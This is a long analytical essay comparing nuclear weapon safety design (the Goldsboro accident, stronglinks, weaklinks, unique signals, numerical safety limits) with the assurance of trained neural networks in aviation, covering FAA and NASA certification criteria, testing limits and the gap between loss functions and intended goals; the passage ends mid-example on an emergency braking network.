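# Can Training Objectives and Data Stand In for Design Intent in Safety Arguments?

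## What design intent does in a nuclear weapon safety argument

A safety argument is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Engineers call the full written version a safety case. For an engineered mechanism, the argument usually starts from design intent, which is what the makers meant the mechanism and each of its safety-relevant parts to do and not to do. An engineer can say what a switch is for, why it has its shape and material, and which physical property makes it behave as it should.

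Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, fit this pattern badly. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that an automatic procedure sets during training. Nobody wrote those numbers, so critics say there is no design intent on which to base an argument. One reply is that the developers' intent is present in the formula that scores the network during training, in the training data or in the training process. The counter-reply is that a network can satisfy all three and still learn a different goal. Whether an intent exists is therefore a separate question from whether its existence gives any reason to believe that the trained network carries it out. This debate is a reconstruction, with premises from weapon engineers and AI researchers who were mostly not answering one another.

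Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the older kind of argument. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has published a good deal of its reasoning. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) sums up Sandia's task as "always/never", meaning that the weapon must always work if the president authorises its use and never otherwise.

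### The Goldsboro accident

Until the late 1950s, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from American bombs during most operations, so that a crash could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. Fear of a surprise attack made last-minute assembly impractical. In the sealed-pit weapons that followed, the nuclear core sits permanently inside a shell of high explosive. When detonators fire the shell, it compresses the core, causing a nuclear explosion. Safety now depended on keeping energy away from the detonators and the explosive. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of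 Staff in 1958 called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first.

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell from the aircraft as it broke up. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that describes what happened to one of them. The crew could arm the bomb's generator from the cockpit by pulling a pin with a lanyard, but the twisting of the weapons bay pulled the pin instead. As the bomb dropped clear, a cable came out and the generator began to supply power. Pressure-sensitive switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, the batteries came on, and at impact a crush switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and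 had left on safe, prevented a nuclear explosion. The Sandia reports of February 1961, which the National Security Archive (2022) has published in fuller form, also state that apart from this switch, the bomb went through its normal arming sequence.

Almost every part did what its designers meant it to do when a bomb leaves an aircraft. The designers had tied the arming steps to the physical conditions of delivery, and the accident reproduced those conditions. As *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) points out, dropping a bomb creates essentially the same environment whether or not anyone means to drop it.

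The remaining switch wasn't much of a barrier either. Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, described it in 1969 as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (KVPR, 2013). A 28-volt signal operated it, and Plummer and Greenwood observe that 28 volts can reach the terminals of a safety device relatively easily in a fire. According to Donnell's conference slides, switches of this type operated inadvertently in 25 cases between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction or human error.

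The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to the armed position but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation. The bomb was therefore protected partly by damage that nobody had planned. (The Defense Department's summary says that no explosion occurred, but the 1987 review says that the bomb's high explosive detonated.)

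Safety analysts of the period routinely relied on unplanned damage to make a weapon safe. They assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and open the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. They then used these assumptions in increasingly sophisticated fault trees and computer models. Plummer and Greenwood point out that some of the assumptions had no technical basis, and that a short to ground might cause further damage. They thought the basic mistake was to expect an accident to turn "charred insulation or melted solder" into a safety device. The modern design also relies on melting, but an engineer has chosen which parts melt and when.

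### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers developed their present approach mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. It uses three principles, which Donnell defines. Isolation is the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy, meaning energy that can make them work. Incompatibility is the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". Inoperability is the predictable inability of weapon elements to function.

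To achieve isolation, designers put the parts essential to a nuclear detonation inside an exclusion region, a volume surrounded by an energy barrier. A perfect barrier would prevent intended detonations as well as accidental ones, so the barrier needs a gate, called a stronglink. This rugged mechanical device blocks energy from the detonation-critical parts until it receives the intended signal. Weapons generally have two stronglinks in series, with different mechanisms, so that one kind of failure is less likely to open both.

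Any barrier will fail in a hot enough fire or a severe enough crush. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs for detonation and that fails irreversibly in an accident before the isolation does. The weaklink is often the capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonators. In a worked example from Donnell's slides, the capacitor fails at 300°F and the stronglink at 1,100°F, so as the region heats up, the capacitor is destroyed while the stronglink still isolates. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares this to asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice-cream bar will melt first. If a downed power line strikes the weapon and there is no fire, the weaklink stays intact and safety depends on the two stronglinks.

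Sandia calls the combination assured safety, meaning that compatible energy stays isolated from the detonation-critical parts until after the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. The argument depends on the capacitor failing before the stronglink, so it does not require predicting how long a fire will burn or which way an aircraft will roll. However, both parts must be exposed to the same fire. In the first generation of stronglinks, the capacitor was not always close by, and Plummer and Greenwood concede that a local hot spot could compromise the stronglink before the capacitor had failed.

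The definitions of "predictable" and "first principles" set the standard of proof. Donnell defines predictable as "certain to happen based on knowledge and experience", and the knowledge must concern attributes that are identifiable, analyzable, testable, controllable and verifiable. Brewer (2014) explains in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* that engineers must therefore be able to name the safety-critical characteristics, analyse them with available techniques, demonstrate them by measurement, produce them repeatably and show that they met their requirements. He adds that "certain" in practice often means a high degree of confidence. A weaklink must rely on a first principle, which is an inherent physical or chemical characteristic, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength, that gives a predictable response to a specified stimulus.

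### The operator's intent and the designer's intent

Incompatibility addresses the problem that Goldsboro exposed. A fall and a change of air pressure can occur in both a mission and a crash, so the weapon needs an input that a crash will not produce. That input is the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes its purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate".

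The signal is a sequence, often of 24 events, each of type A or type B. The events reach the stronglink one at a time, and its steel teeth hold the matching pattern. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a wrong event locks it in a safe condition. Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze with no way back, in which one wrong turn ends the attempt. The pattern is usually not secret, because it is meant to guard against accidents.

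The designers do not know how a burning aircraft's wiring will behave, so they choose a pattern without assuming that the wiring will behave randomly. If damaged equipment produced A and B with equal probability, it would generate a pattern of 23 As followed by one B with probability (1/2)²⁴, about 6 in 100 million. If it produced A 23 times out of 24, the probability would be (23/24)²³ × (1/24), about 1.6 in 100. Using equal numbers of As and Bs removes this weakness, because any bias towards one type then makes the pattern less likely. Strict alternation, ABAB and so on, also has equal numbers, but a live wire swinging between two contacts could easily produce it. Spray and Cooper therefore balance the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as well. For one pattern of this kind, their formula gives a worst case of about one in eight million. They warn against reading such a figure as an actual probability,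 because it covers only accidents in which each event depends on the one before.

With this arrangement, engineers can also leave most of the aircraft out of the safety argument. They do not have to show that the wiring between the operator's controls and the stronglink behaves safely in a fire, as long as that wiring never stores the pattern and passes on only one event at a time.

"Intent" therefore has two senses in this field. The operator's intent is a decision to use the weapon on a particular occasion, and the unique signal carries it. One early device is even named the Intent Stronglink. The designer's intent is an account of what each part is for, and it holds whether or not anyone ever uses the weapon. Sandia records it in a safety theme, which Brewer's 2014 slides define as "a high-level, concise expression of what will be isolated, inoperable and/or incompatible". For the weapon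 described so far, the theme might be that firing energy stays outside the exclusion region until the unique signals arrive, and that in a fire the capacitor fails before the barrier does. Designers then write a detailed account of the subsystems that are to achieve this, and keep checking, in Donnell's words, the "how" against the "what". Another Sandia paper, *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles* (1998), treats such a theme as essential because choosing principles is only one step towards a safe design.

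It is the designer's intent that critics find missing in a neural network.

### Numerical limits and the limits of testing

In January 1968, a B-52 crash at Thule, Greenland, scattered radioactive material. Two months later, Carl Walske, chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set numerical safety limits for new nuclear weapons. A 2009 Department of Energy order retains these limits. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal environments. Abnormal environments are those in which the weapon must stay safe but need not remain fully reliable.

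No single device could plausibly meet such figures, so designers divide the task. They use three safety subsystems, each with a failure probability below one in a thousand. In normal handling all three stand between the weapon and a detonation:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

In an accident they count on only two, which gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. The probability that A and B both fail is P(A) × P(B given A), which equals P(A) × P(B) only when A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails. If whatever defeats one subsystem always defeats the other, P(B given A) is 1, and the pair fails once in a thousand accidents, which is a thousand times too often. Brewer gives the example of a flood that submerges two components. The water reacts chemically with one, breaching its barrier, and short-circuits the other. Designers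 guard against such common causes by using different materials and types of energy, physical separation, and sometimes different design teams. Brewer acknowledges that data on such accidents are too scarce to prove independence, so engineers must defend it with technical reasons and judgement.

Testing cannot fill the gap, according to Donnell, because destructive tests in the specified accident environments cost too much, the facilities for them do not exist, and no number of tests would be adequate when nobody can list all the accidents that might happen. A test that confirms how a part behaves in a fire often destroys it, so the tested part cannot go into the stockpile.

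Demonstrating these limits statistically would also take an impractical number of tests. According to Brewer's 2018 slides, 50% confidence that one subsystem meets its one-in-a-thousand limit requires about 700 tests without a failure, and that covers only one subset of conditions. The figure comes from solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.5, which gives n ≈ 693. For 95% confidence, n rises to about 3,000. Testing a whole weapon directly against the one-in-a-million limit would take nearly 700,000 trials for 50% confidence. Wolfgang similarly argues that component tests would use up far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons.

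Sandia therefore says that it "asserts" nuclear safety. The assertion rests on design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separately funded group of assessors can challenge any part of it. The one-in-a-billion figure is a design target supported by argument rather than measurement, and Donnell admits that some aspects of real designs never reach the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

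### Four steps from purpose to hardware

This reasoning can be put into four steps, although Sandia's papers do not present it as a numbered argument. The steps for the capacitor are as follows.

1. The designers state a purpose: in a fire, the capacitor must stop working before the isolation fails.
2. They choose a mechanism for that purpose: a capacitor made of materials with a low melting temperature, close to the stronglink so that both meet the same heat.
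3. They give a physical reason why the mechanism works: melting temperature is a property of the material, and a part that fails at 300°F fails before one that lasts until 1,100°F.
4. They check that the factory built the part as designed. Donnell lists tight control over design changes, verification of materials and manufacturing processes, and sampling and testing throughout the weapon's life.

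The third and fourth steps, the physics and the inspection, give reason to believe that a part is safe, but the first step does not. The ready-safe switch had a clear purpose, and it still operated inadvertently in dozens of weapons. The first-generation capacitors also had a clear purpose, but they sat too far from their stronglinks.

The stated purpose also limits what engineers have to prove. A weapon has many parts, and a crash can affect them in an enormous number of ways. Designers use the safety theme to pick out the few facts that need proof, such as the order in which two parts fail, and to keep the number of safety-critical parts small enough to study each one. The stated purpose also defines failure, since an inspector can find a capacitor defective only by comparing it with what somebody meant it to be. The solder in an older bomb might well have melted in time to keep the bomb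 safe, but its engineers had no grounds for saying so in advance and no reason to stop a supplier from changing the alloy. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the 1987 review, a formal review of the existing stockpile in the mid-1970s found that for some abnormal environments analysts could not even show how unsafe a weapon was.

Nuclear weapons are also a favourable case for this kind of argument. A weapon spends nearly all its life unpowered and in storage, so most of its safety features can be passive and don't have to detect or decide anything. Brewer contrasts it with a passenger aircraft, which has to fly safely repeatedly and so needs features that act. A neural network in use resembles the aircraft more than the weapon. If a safety argument for a network is difficult because the network has to act, that difficulty is therefore not evidence about design intent.

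### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, and its outputs are also numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. The inputs pass through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. The numbers that each layer multiplies by are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture. The weights usually start at random values, and the output is useless at that stage.

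Training needs data and a loss function. In the simplest case, the data are examples with correct answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". The loss function is a formula that scores the network's outputs, with lower scores for better ones. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the highest losses.

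The training program then repeats one short cycle. It runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the average loss L. For every weight w it calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After thousands or millions of cycles, the network usually performs well on examples like those in the data, and developers check this on examples they kept out of training.

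Language models learn in the same way at first, with the next word or word fragment of a text as the correct answer. Developers then often train them further with rewards, which are scores for whole responses that come from human ratings, other models or automatic checks. In this stage, the program adjusts the weights to raise the reward instead of to lower the loss.

People choose the architecture, the data, the loss function or reward, the step size, and when to stop training, but they do not choose the value of any particular weight. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. The range and frequency of situations in those examples make up the training distribution, and many different settings of the weights can score equally well on it while giving different outputs on inputs outside it.

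## The objection that trained weights embody no design intent

Developers choose almost everything about a neural network except its weights, which determine what it does. This is a problem for engineers who want to put neural networks in aircraft, because aviation regulators expect designers to be able to explain every aspect of a design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that with AI "the implementation is learned, rather than designed". In ordinary engineering, designers derive each component's requirements from those of the system above it, and they can explain how the lower requirements serve the higher ones. They can't do this for a trained network, because its lowest level consists only of weights, perhaps thousands of them, which are used in basic arithmetic and which nobody can trace to a higher requirement.

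Put together with Sandia's reasoning about weapons, this gives the following objection.

1. A first-principles safety argument needs a stated purpose for each part that safety depends on, and a known reason why the part fulfils it.
2. The safety of a trained network depends on its weights.
3. Nobody assigned a purpose to any weight.
4. Where there is no first-principles argument, testing is the only evidence left.

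Conclusion: a safety argument for a trained network can rest only on testing.

Donnell supports the demand for purposes when he says that requirements must flow down from the whole weapon to each safety-critical feature. Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, supports the claim about weights in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), where he told a conference that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements. The argument's conclusion would be serious for any system with weapon-like safety limits, since Donnell considers it "impossible to test-in safety". The FAA does not go as far as that conclusion. Its roadmap proposes extensive stress testing but also mentions formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour.

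### Three properties for approving aircraft equipment

A set of draft criteria for aircraft equipment helps to show where the damage lies. The FAA began the work with a workshop in December 2015, looking for a few properties that would together be enough to justify approving a product. The group settled on three, called the Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out:

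- Intent: the defined intended behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: the implementation must match the defined intended behaviour "under foreseeable operating conditions".
- Innocuity: if there is "any part of the implementation that is not required" by that behaviour, it must have "no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders, including regulators, need the product to do and not to do. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. The properties are not official guidance, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them too abstract to serve as a complete means of certification without refinement. However, they separate three questions that the objection combines.

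*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to a neural network. Engineers at General Electric companies wrote it for the FAA, using the example of a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. Software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 pixels, and the 128 brightness values pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to the two outputs. This tiny network has 128 × 16 + 16 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 2,256 weights between neurons, and nobody gave any of them a purpose.

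Training undermines Intent least, because this property compares a written record with what people want, neither of which is the network. Engineers can write "the system shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line" before any training, and other engineers can check whether that is the right requirement. The difficulty arises at a more detailed level, because nobody can write out which patterns of pixels count as a runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say that behavioural intent for such systems "emerges implicitly from training" instead of from explicit statements. Paul and colleagues respond by adding conditions on the training data to their argument for Intent, which raises the separate dispute over whether data can act as requirements.

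Correctness relates the record to the finished network, so engineers can at least measure it on examples. The runway network learned from 179,327 simulated images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. On another 26,396 images, its squared error was between about 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daylight conditions and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images did better in the morning, with an error of 2.3, but its error at night was 103. The definition requires correct behaviour under all foreseeable conditions, but these figures cover only the conditions included in the images, which all came from one runway at one simulated airport.

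Conventional software has the same gap between tested and untested conditions, but its engineers can bridge it in stages. Holloway describes a product with several tiers, from the written behaviour down to the code, in which engineers show that each tier is correct with respect to the one above. He says they need the intermediate tiers because nobody has a trustworthy way to compare the top directly with the bottom, except in unrealistically simple cases. A trained network has very little between its top and bottom tiers. The loss of traceability therefore removes the usual way of showing Correctness, although the network may still be correct.

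### Why innocuity is the hardest to show

Holloway gives two reasons for an innocuity requirement. A manufacturer may reuse an existing component that does more than the new product needs, and design decisions may add features that no stakeholder asked for. In both cases, the engineers must show that the extra functionality does no harm.

Engineers can look for unintended behaviour in ordinary software. According to the abstract of a 2022 conference talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, such behaviour is associated with an identifiable structure, such as particular lines of code. Engineers run tests derived from the requirements and record which lines the tests reach. If a line never runs, either the tests are incomplete or the line does something that no requirement calls for, and someone can read it to find out which.

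Engineers learn nothing about a neural network from this method. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. That leaves no unexercised part to inspect. The same weight may contribute to a good estimate in daylight and a dangerous one at night, and an engineer cannot remove its contribution to the second without affecting the first. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them back to requirements. When they cannot, the phrase "any part of the implementation that is not required" does not refer to anything definite.

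Engineers avoid this problem by reasoning from the network's possible failures instead of its parts. They list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then require either the component or the equipment downstream of it to deal with each one. In the runway system, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the engineers have listed and dealt with every possible failure, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

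The inference is valid, but it depends on the list being complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world, and the FAA warns that a network's anomalous behaviour may not be "even identifiable". The example check would also miss a mistake that all three networks had learned, because their outputs would agree and the flight management system would announce nothing.

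Still, the Overarching Properties do not rule out a component just because it is opaque. Holloway says that the safety assessment must cover the whole implementation, but may do so by setting limits on portions that engineers cannot analyse directly, such as commercial off-the-shelf products. A network could in principle qualify this way. Its approval would then depend on the limits and the equipment that enforces them, and no weight would need its own purpose.

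### NASA's version of the demands

In May 2024, Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center set out what evidence regulators might need for machine-learned components in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*. They focus mainly on networks that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed once in service. They ask that a component's contributions to the aircraft's functions be correct and consistent "with respect to a validated functional intent", and that its contributions to safety be benign, meaning that it does not cause or contribute to a harmful failure of the aircraft.

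This largely matches the Overarching Properties. Validating the functional intent corresponds to Intent, and being correct with respect to that intent corresponds to Correctness. The demand for benign contributions corresponds to Innocuity, but it applies to the component as a whole, so engineers don't have to sort the weights into those the intended behaviour requires and those it does not. They must still show that the whole component behaves acceptably on inputs they have never tried.

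The report calls this ability generalizability, meaning that a model performs as required on inputs that come from its intended operating conditions but were not used in development. The report says generalizability "can only be empirically determined" because nobody can sample every possible input. Developers measure the average error on the training data and on separate test data, and set a limit on the difference. The test data stand in for real use, so they must be independent of the training data and follow the same distribution. The report adds that conditions in service are rarely identical to those in development.

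NASA's engineers come close to the objection's conclusion. They describe model development as "systematized and partially mechanized trial and error" and say engineers cannot readily trace requirements through to the data and the model for functions such as perception. Some tracing is possible for simple inputs like airspeed and altitude. Their report also recommends other kinds of evidence, including proofs that small changes to an input do not change the answer, and rules extracted from patterns of neuron activity. It does not specify how much evidence would be enough for a component of a given importance.

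### Whether only testing is left

Small networks can be checked by proof as well as by testing. Cofer's slides report an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that either proves that no input in a given range violates a stated property or finds one that does. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction when the two are dangerously close, within 2,750 metres. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Testing might have caught the second result, but no finite set of tests could have established the first for every point in the range.

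Both results required engineers to state the whole network's purpose precisely enough to check, but not to know what any particular weight was for. This works when the inputs are a few numbers with fixed limits, such as distances and headings. It is much harder with camera images, because the networks are larger and nobody can state in terms of pixels what the network should recognise. In 2023 Cofer thought that simple networks could meet even the most demanding assurance level, through formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing, but that complex ones could not yet do so. Three years later, Paul and colleagues still listed as open questions how to test whether a complex dataset is representative and how to quantify a model's probability of failure.

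Safety arguments for large networks therefore depend mostly on testing, and the limits of testing are easy to calculate. Suppose the runway network had made no serious error on any of its 26,396 test images, and suppose each image were an independent sample of the conditions in service. Solving (1 − p)²⁶³⁹⁶ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00011, so the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1 in 8,800 images. That is a good result for many purposes, but the bound is more than 100 times higher than one in a million. The assumption of independence is also generous, because the simulated camera took one frame per second as the aircraft moved along the runway.

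### Materials, drugs and bred animals

The premise about purposes also needs scrutiny, because nuclear weapons rely on things that nobody designed too. The designer of a weaklink chose a material that melts at a suitable temperature, but no engineer decided what that material's melting point would be. A capacitor has a purpose that its individual molecules lack, so the weapon would also fail a demand for purposes at every scale. A defender of neural networks can reasonably say that the relevant part is the whole network, which has a purpose, and that asking for the purpose of a single weight is like asking for the purpose of a single molecule.

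I think this reply succeeds against the premise as stated, but it does not give the network what the weaklink has.

Engineers know a law that governs melting, so they can apply a material's measured melting temperature to other samples of the same composition and to fires that nobody has staged. They also know which circumstances could alter that temperature. A metal's melting point measured in the morning doesn't need to be measured again at night. But the runway network, trained on morning images, went badly wrong in the dark, and nobody has a comparable law for predicting which features of an image will affect a network's answer.

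A network is easier to deal with than a capacitor in that every copy of the weights can be identical, so there is no equivalent of a bad manufacturing batch. But Agogino and colleagues point out that developers have to check that the network performs the same after they adapt it to the aircraft's hardware.

Drugs are a closer comparison. Chemists often find them by screening thousands of compounds and keeping those that have the desired effect. The search has a clear purpose, although nobody assigned a purpose to each atom, and doctors used some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. Regulators approve drugs largely on the results of trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the same arithmetic as for Sandia's subsystems rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in a thousand. Society accepts evidence of this strength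 because patients benefit from the drug, doctors can stop prescribing it, and monitoring continues after approval. If trained weights are like drugs in this respect, the case for their safety rests mostly on testing, but that is not always a fatal weakness. How much it matters depends on the failure rate that the application can tolerate.

Drugs also show that a product with a clear purpose can still cause harm. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It worked as a sedative, but it also caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its withdrawal in West Germany in 1961. In the terms used for aircraft, the drug met its recorded intended behaviour but failed on innocuity. Chemists did not foresee this harm even though they knew the drug's complete molecular structure.

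Animal breeding follows the same pattern. Breeders selected broiler chickens for rapid growth without choosing any of the genes responsible. The chickens grew rapidly but also developed leg disorders. People can rely on experience with many generations of an established breed living in much the same conditions, but developers have no such experience with a newly trained network.

### Having an intent and having a warrant

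These cases separate two claims that the word "intent" can blur. The first is that a thing's makers produced or selected it to do a certain job. The second is that there is good reason to believe it will do that job in all the conditions that the safety argument covers. A safety argument requires the second claim, which this report calls a warrant.

Having a purpose and being reliable are independent. The ready-safe switch in the Goldsboro bomb had a purpose but was not reliable. A boulder has no purpose, but an engineer who knows its mass can be confident that it will stop a car.

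The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas make a similar distinction in their book *Technical Functions* (2010). On their account, whoever ascribes a function to an object must have a justified belief that the object has the relevant capacity. It is not enough that a designer selected the object for that capacity. By that standard, developers who train a network to find runways have selected it for that task, but they must still justify their belief that it can do it.

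Holloway imagines a perfect oracle, Quinn, who answers truthfully whether a product has each of the three properties. If Quinn says yes three times, an official can approve the product without knowing how it was built or whether its builders were competent. Quinn could say yes about a trained network too. Real officials have no oracle, so they look at how the product was developed and use records of design decisions as evidence. The objection is therefore most convincing as a claim about missing evidence. It does not show that a trained network is unsafe or that its makers had no intent.

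An intent can supply some of that evidence if it influenced the making of the thing in a way that made success more likely. Suppose that the runway network could have learned either of two rules, to find the painted centre line or to find the midpoint between the edges of the pavement. On the single runway in its data, both rules might give the same answers. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between them after the network has passed its tests:

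P(line | pass) / P(midpoint | pass) = [P(pass | line) / P(pass | midpoint)] × [P(line) / P(midpoint)]

If both rules are certain to pass the tests, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the tests don't change the odds. The developers wanted the network to learn the painted-line rule, but their wish can affect the result only through the last ratio. It therefore counts as evidence only if something they did in training made the network more likely to learn that rule than the other.

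## The loss function as a statement of intent

Developers can make a network more likely to learn one rule than another by choosing the loss function. The simplest reply to the objection about weights is that people choose this function, it defines which outputs count as good, and training moves every weight to improve the score. On this view, the weights collectively have a purpose, since they have their present values only because somebody wrote down a target.

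At least one aviation regulator already treats the loss function as a design decision. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks manufacturers to describe how their loss function relates to the performance measures and to keep the curves showing how the loss changed during training. The resulting file contains a stated purpose and a record of work towards it, much like the file on a weaklink.

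The formula contains less of the purpose than this suggests. A network that tells cats from dogs and one that detects runway signs can both use −log p and differ only in their data. Developers also choose loss functions partly for convenience. In a yes-or-no task, they usually care about the share of wrong answers, but a tiny change to one weight rarely alters that share. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the training program in adjusting the weights, so developers train on a smoother formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use a substitution of this kind as their first example of the gap between what developers want and what they train for.

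### The training problem as a formula

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general training problem as follows, simplifying an equation that Hu and Xing proposed in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (2021):

minimise over θ: L̃(f_θ) = Ẽ(f_θ) + λ × Ω(f_θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and f_θ is the function the network computes with them. Ẽ, the experience term, measures how well the network does on the task. It might be the average of −log p over the training examples, or the average reward with its sign reversed. The tilde marks a quantity that comes from the available training data. Ω is a penalty, such as the sum of the squared weights, that steers training towards simpler or more stable solutions, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Only Ẽ has much to do with the task, so any intent in the formula is mostly in Ẽ.

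Developers need the penalty because their data and computing power are limited. With unlimited amounts of both, they could drop it and search all possible functions for the f with the lowest L(f). This L, without the tilde, is the average loss over the situations the network will meet in use.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Many people who work on machine learning speak as if the function f_θ̂, where θ̂ is the set of weights that training produced, always minimizes the loss L. Maier and colleagues call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that it is almost certainly false for any realistic system, even one with a perfect loss function.

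Their argument splits the excess risk, which is the difference between the trained network's loss in use and the lowest possible loss, into three parts:

L(trained) − L(ideal) = [L(trained) − L(best fit)] + [L(best fit) − L(best network)] + [L(best network) − L(ideal)]

The ideal is the best function of any kind, the best network is the best function the chosen architecture can represent, and the best fit is the network with the lowest loss on the training data. The optimisation error is the trained network's loss minus the best fit's, the estimation error is the best fit's loss minus the best network's, and the approximation error is the best network's loss minus the ideal's. If the losses are 0.18 for the trained network, 0.17 for the best fit, 0.12 for the best network and 0.10 for the ideal, the excess risk is 0.08, which is the sum of an optimisation error of 0.01, an estimation error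 of 0.05 and an approximation error of 0.02.

The runway network from General Electric's example has all three problems. With 2,256 weights, it cannot represent every function of 128 pixels, which causes approximation error. Its images came from one simulated runway, which causes estimation error, because the network that best fits them is probably not the best one for real airports. Training also stopped after a finite number of steps, very likely short of the best fit. Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential because limited data change the objective itself, so a network can learn the wrong goal even if its developers wrote down the right one.

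They conclude that any single non-zero error is enough to falsify the assumption. This is slightly too strong mathematically, because they treat all three errors as non-negative when the optimisation error can be negative. The weights that fit the training data best are often not the ones that do best in use, which is why developers sometimes stop training early. If stopping early gave a loss of 0.15 in the example, the optimisation error would be −0.02 and the network would be closer to the ideal. The assumption still fails, though, because no trained network can beat the best network of its architecture, so the excess risk is never smaller than the approximation error.

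### Whether a bounded shortfall is enough

A safety argument seldom needs a requirement to be met exactly. Sandia's engineers allow each safety subsystem to fail up to once in a thousand times, and they argue that the rate stays below that figure. A similar argument for a network would have to show that its excess risk stays below some limit, and that a low loss then means people are safe.

The answer can be yes, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows with an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on the taxiing aircraft takes a series of images, and a network looks for "No Entry" signs in them. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6, so it fails when the network misses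 the sign in 7 or more. If m is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting this equal to 0.0002 gives m ≈ 0.124. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of eight is therefore good enough, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

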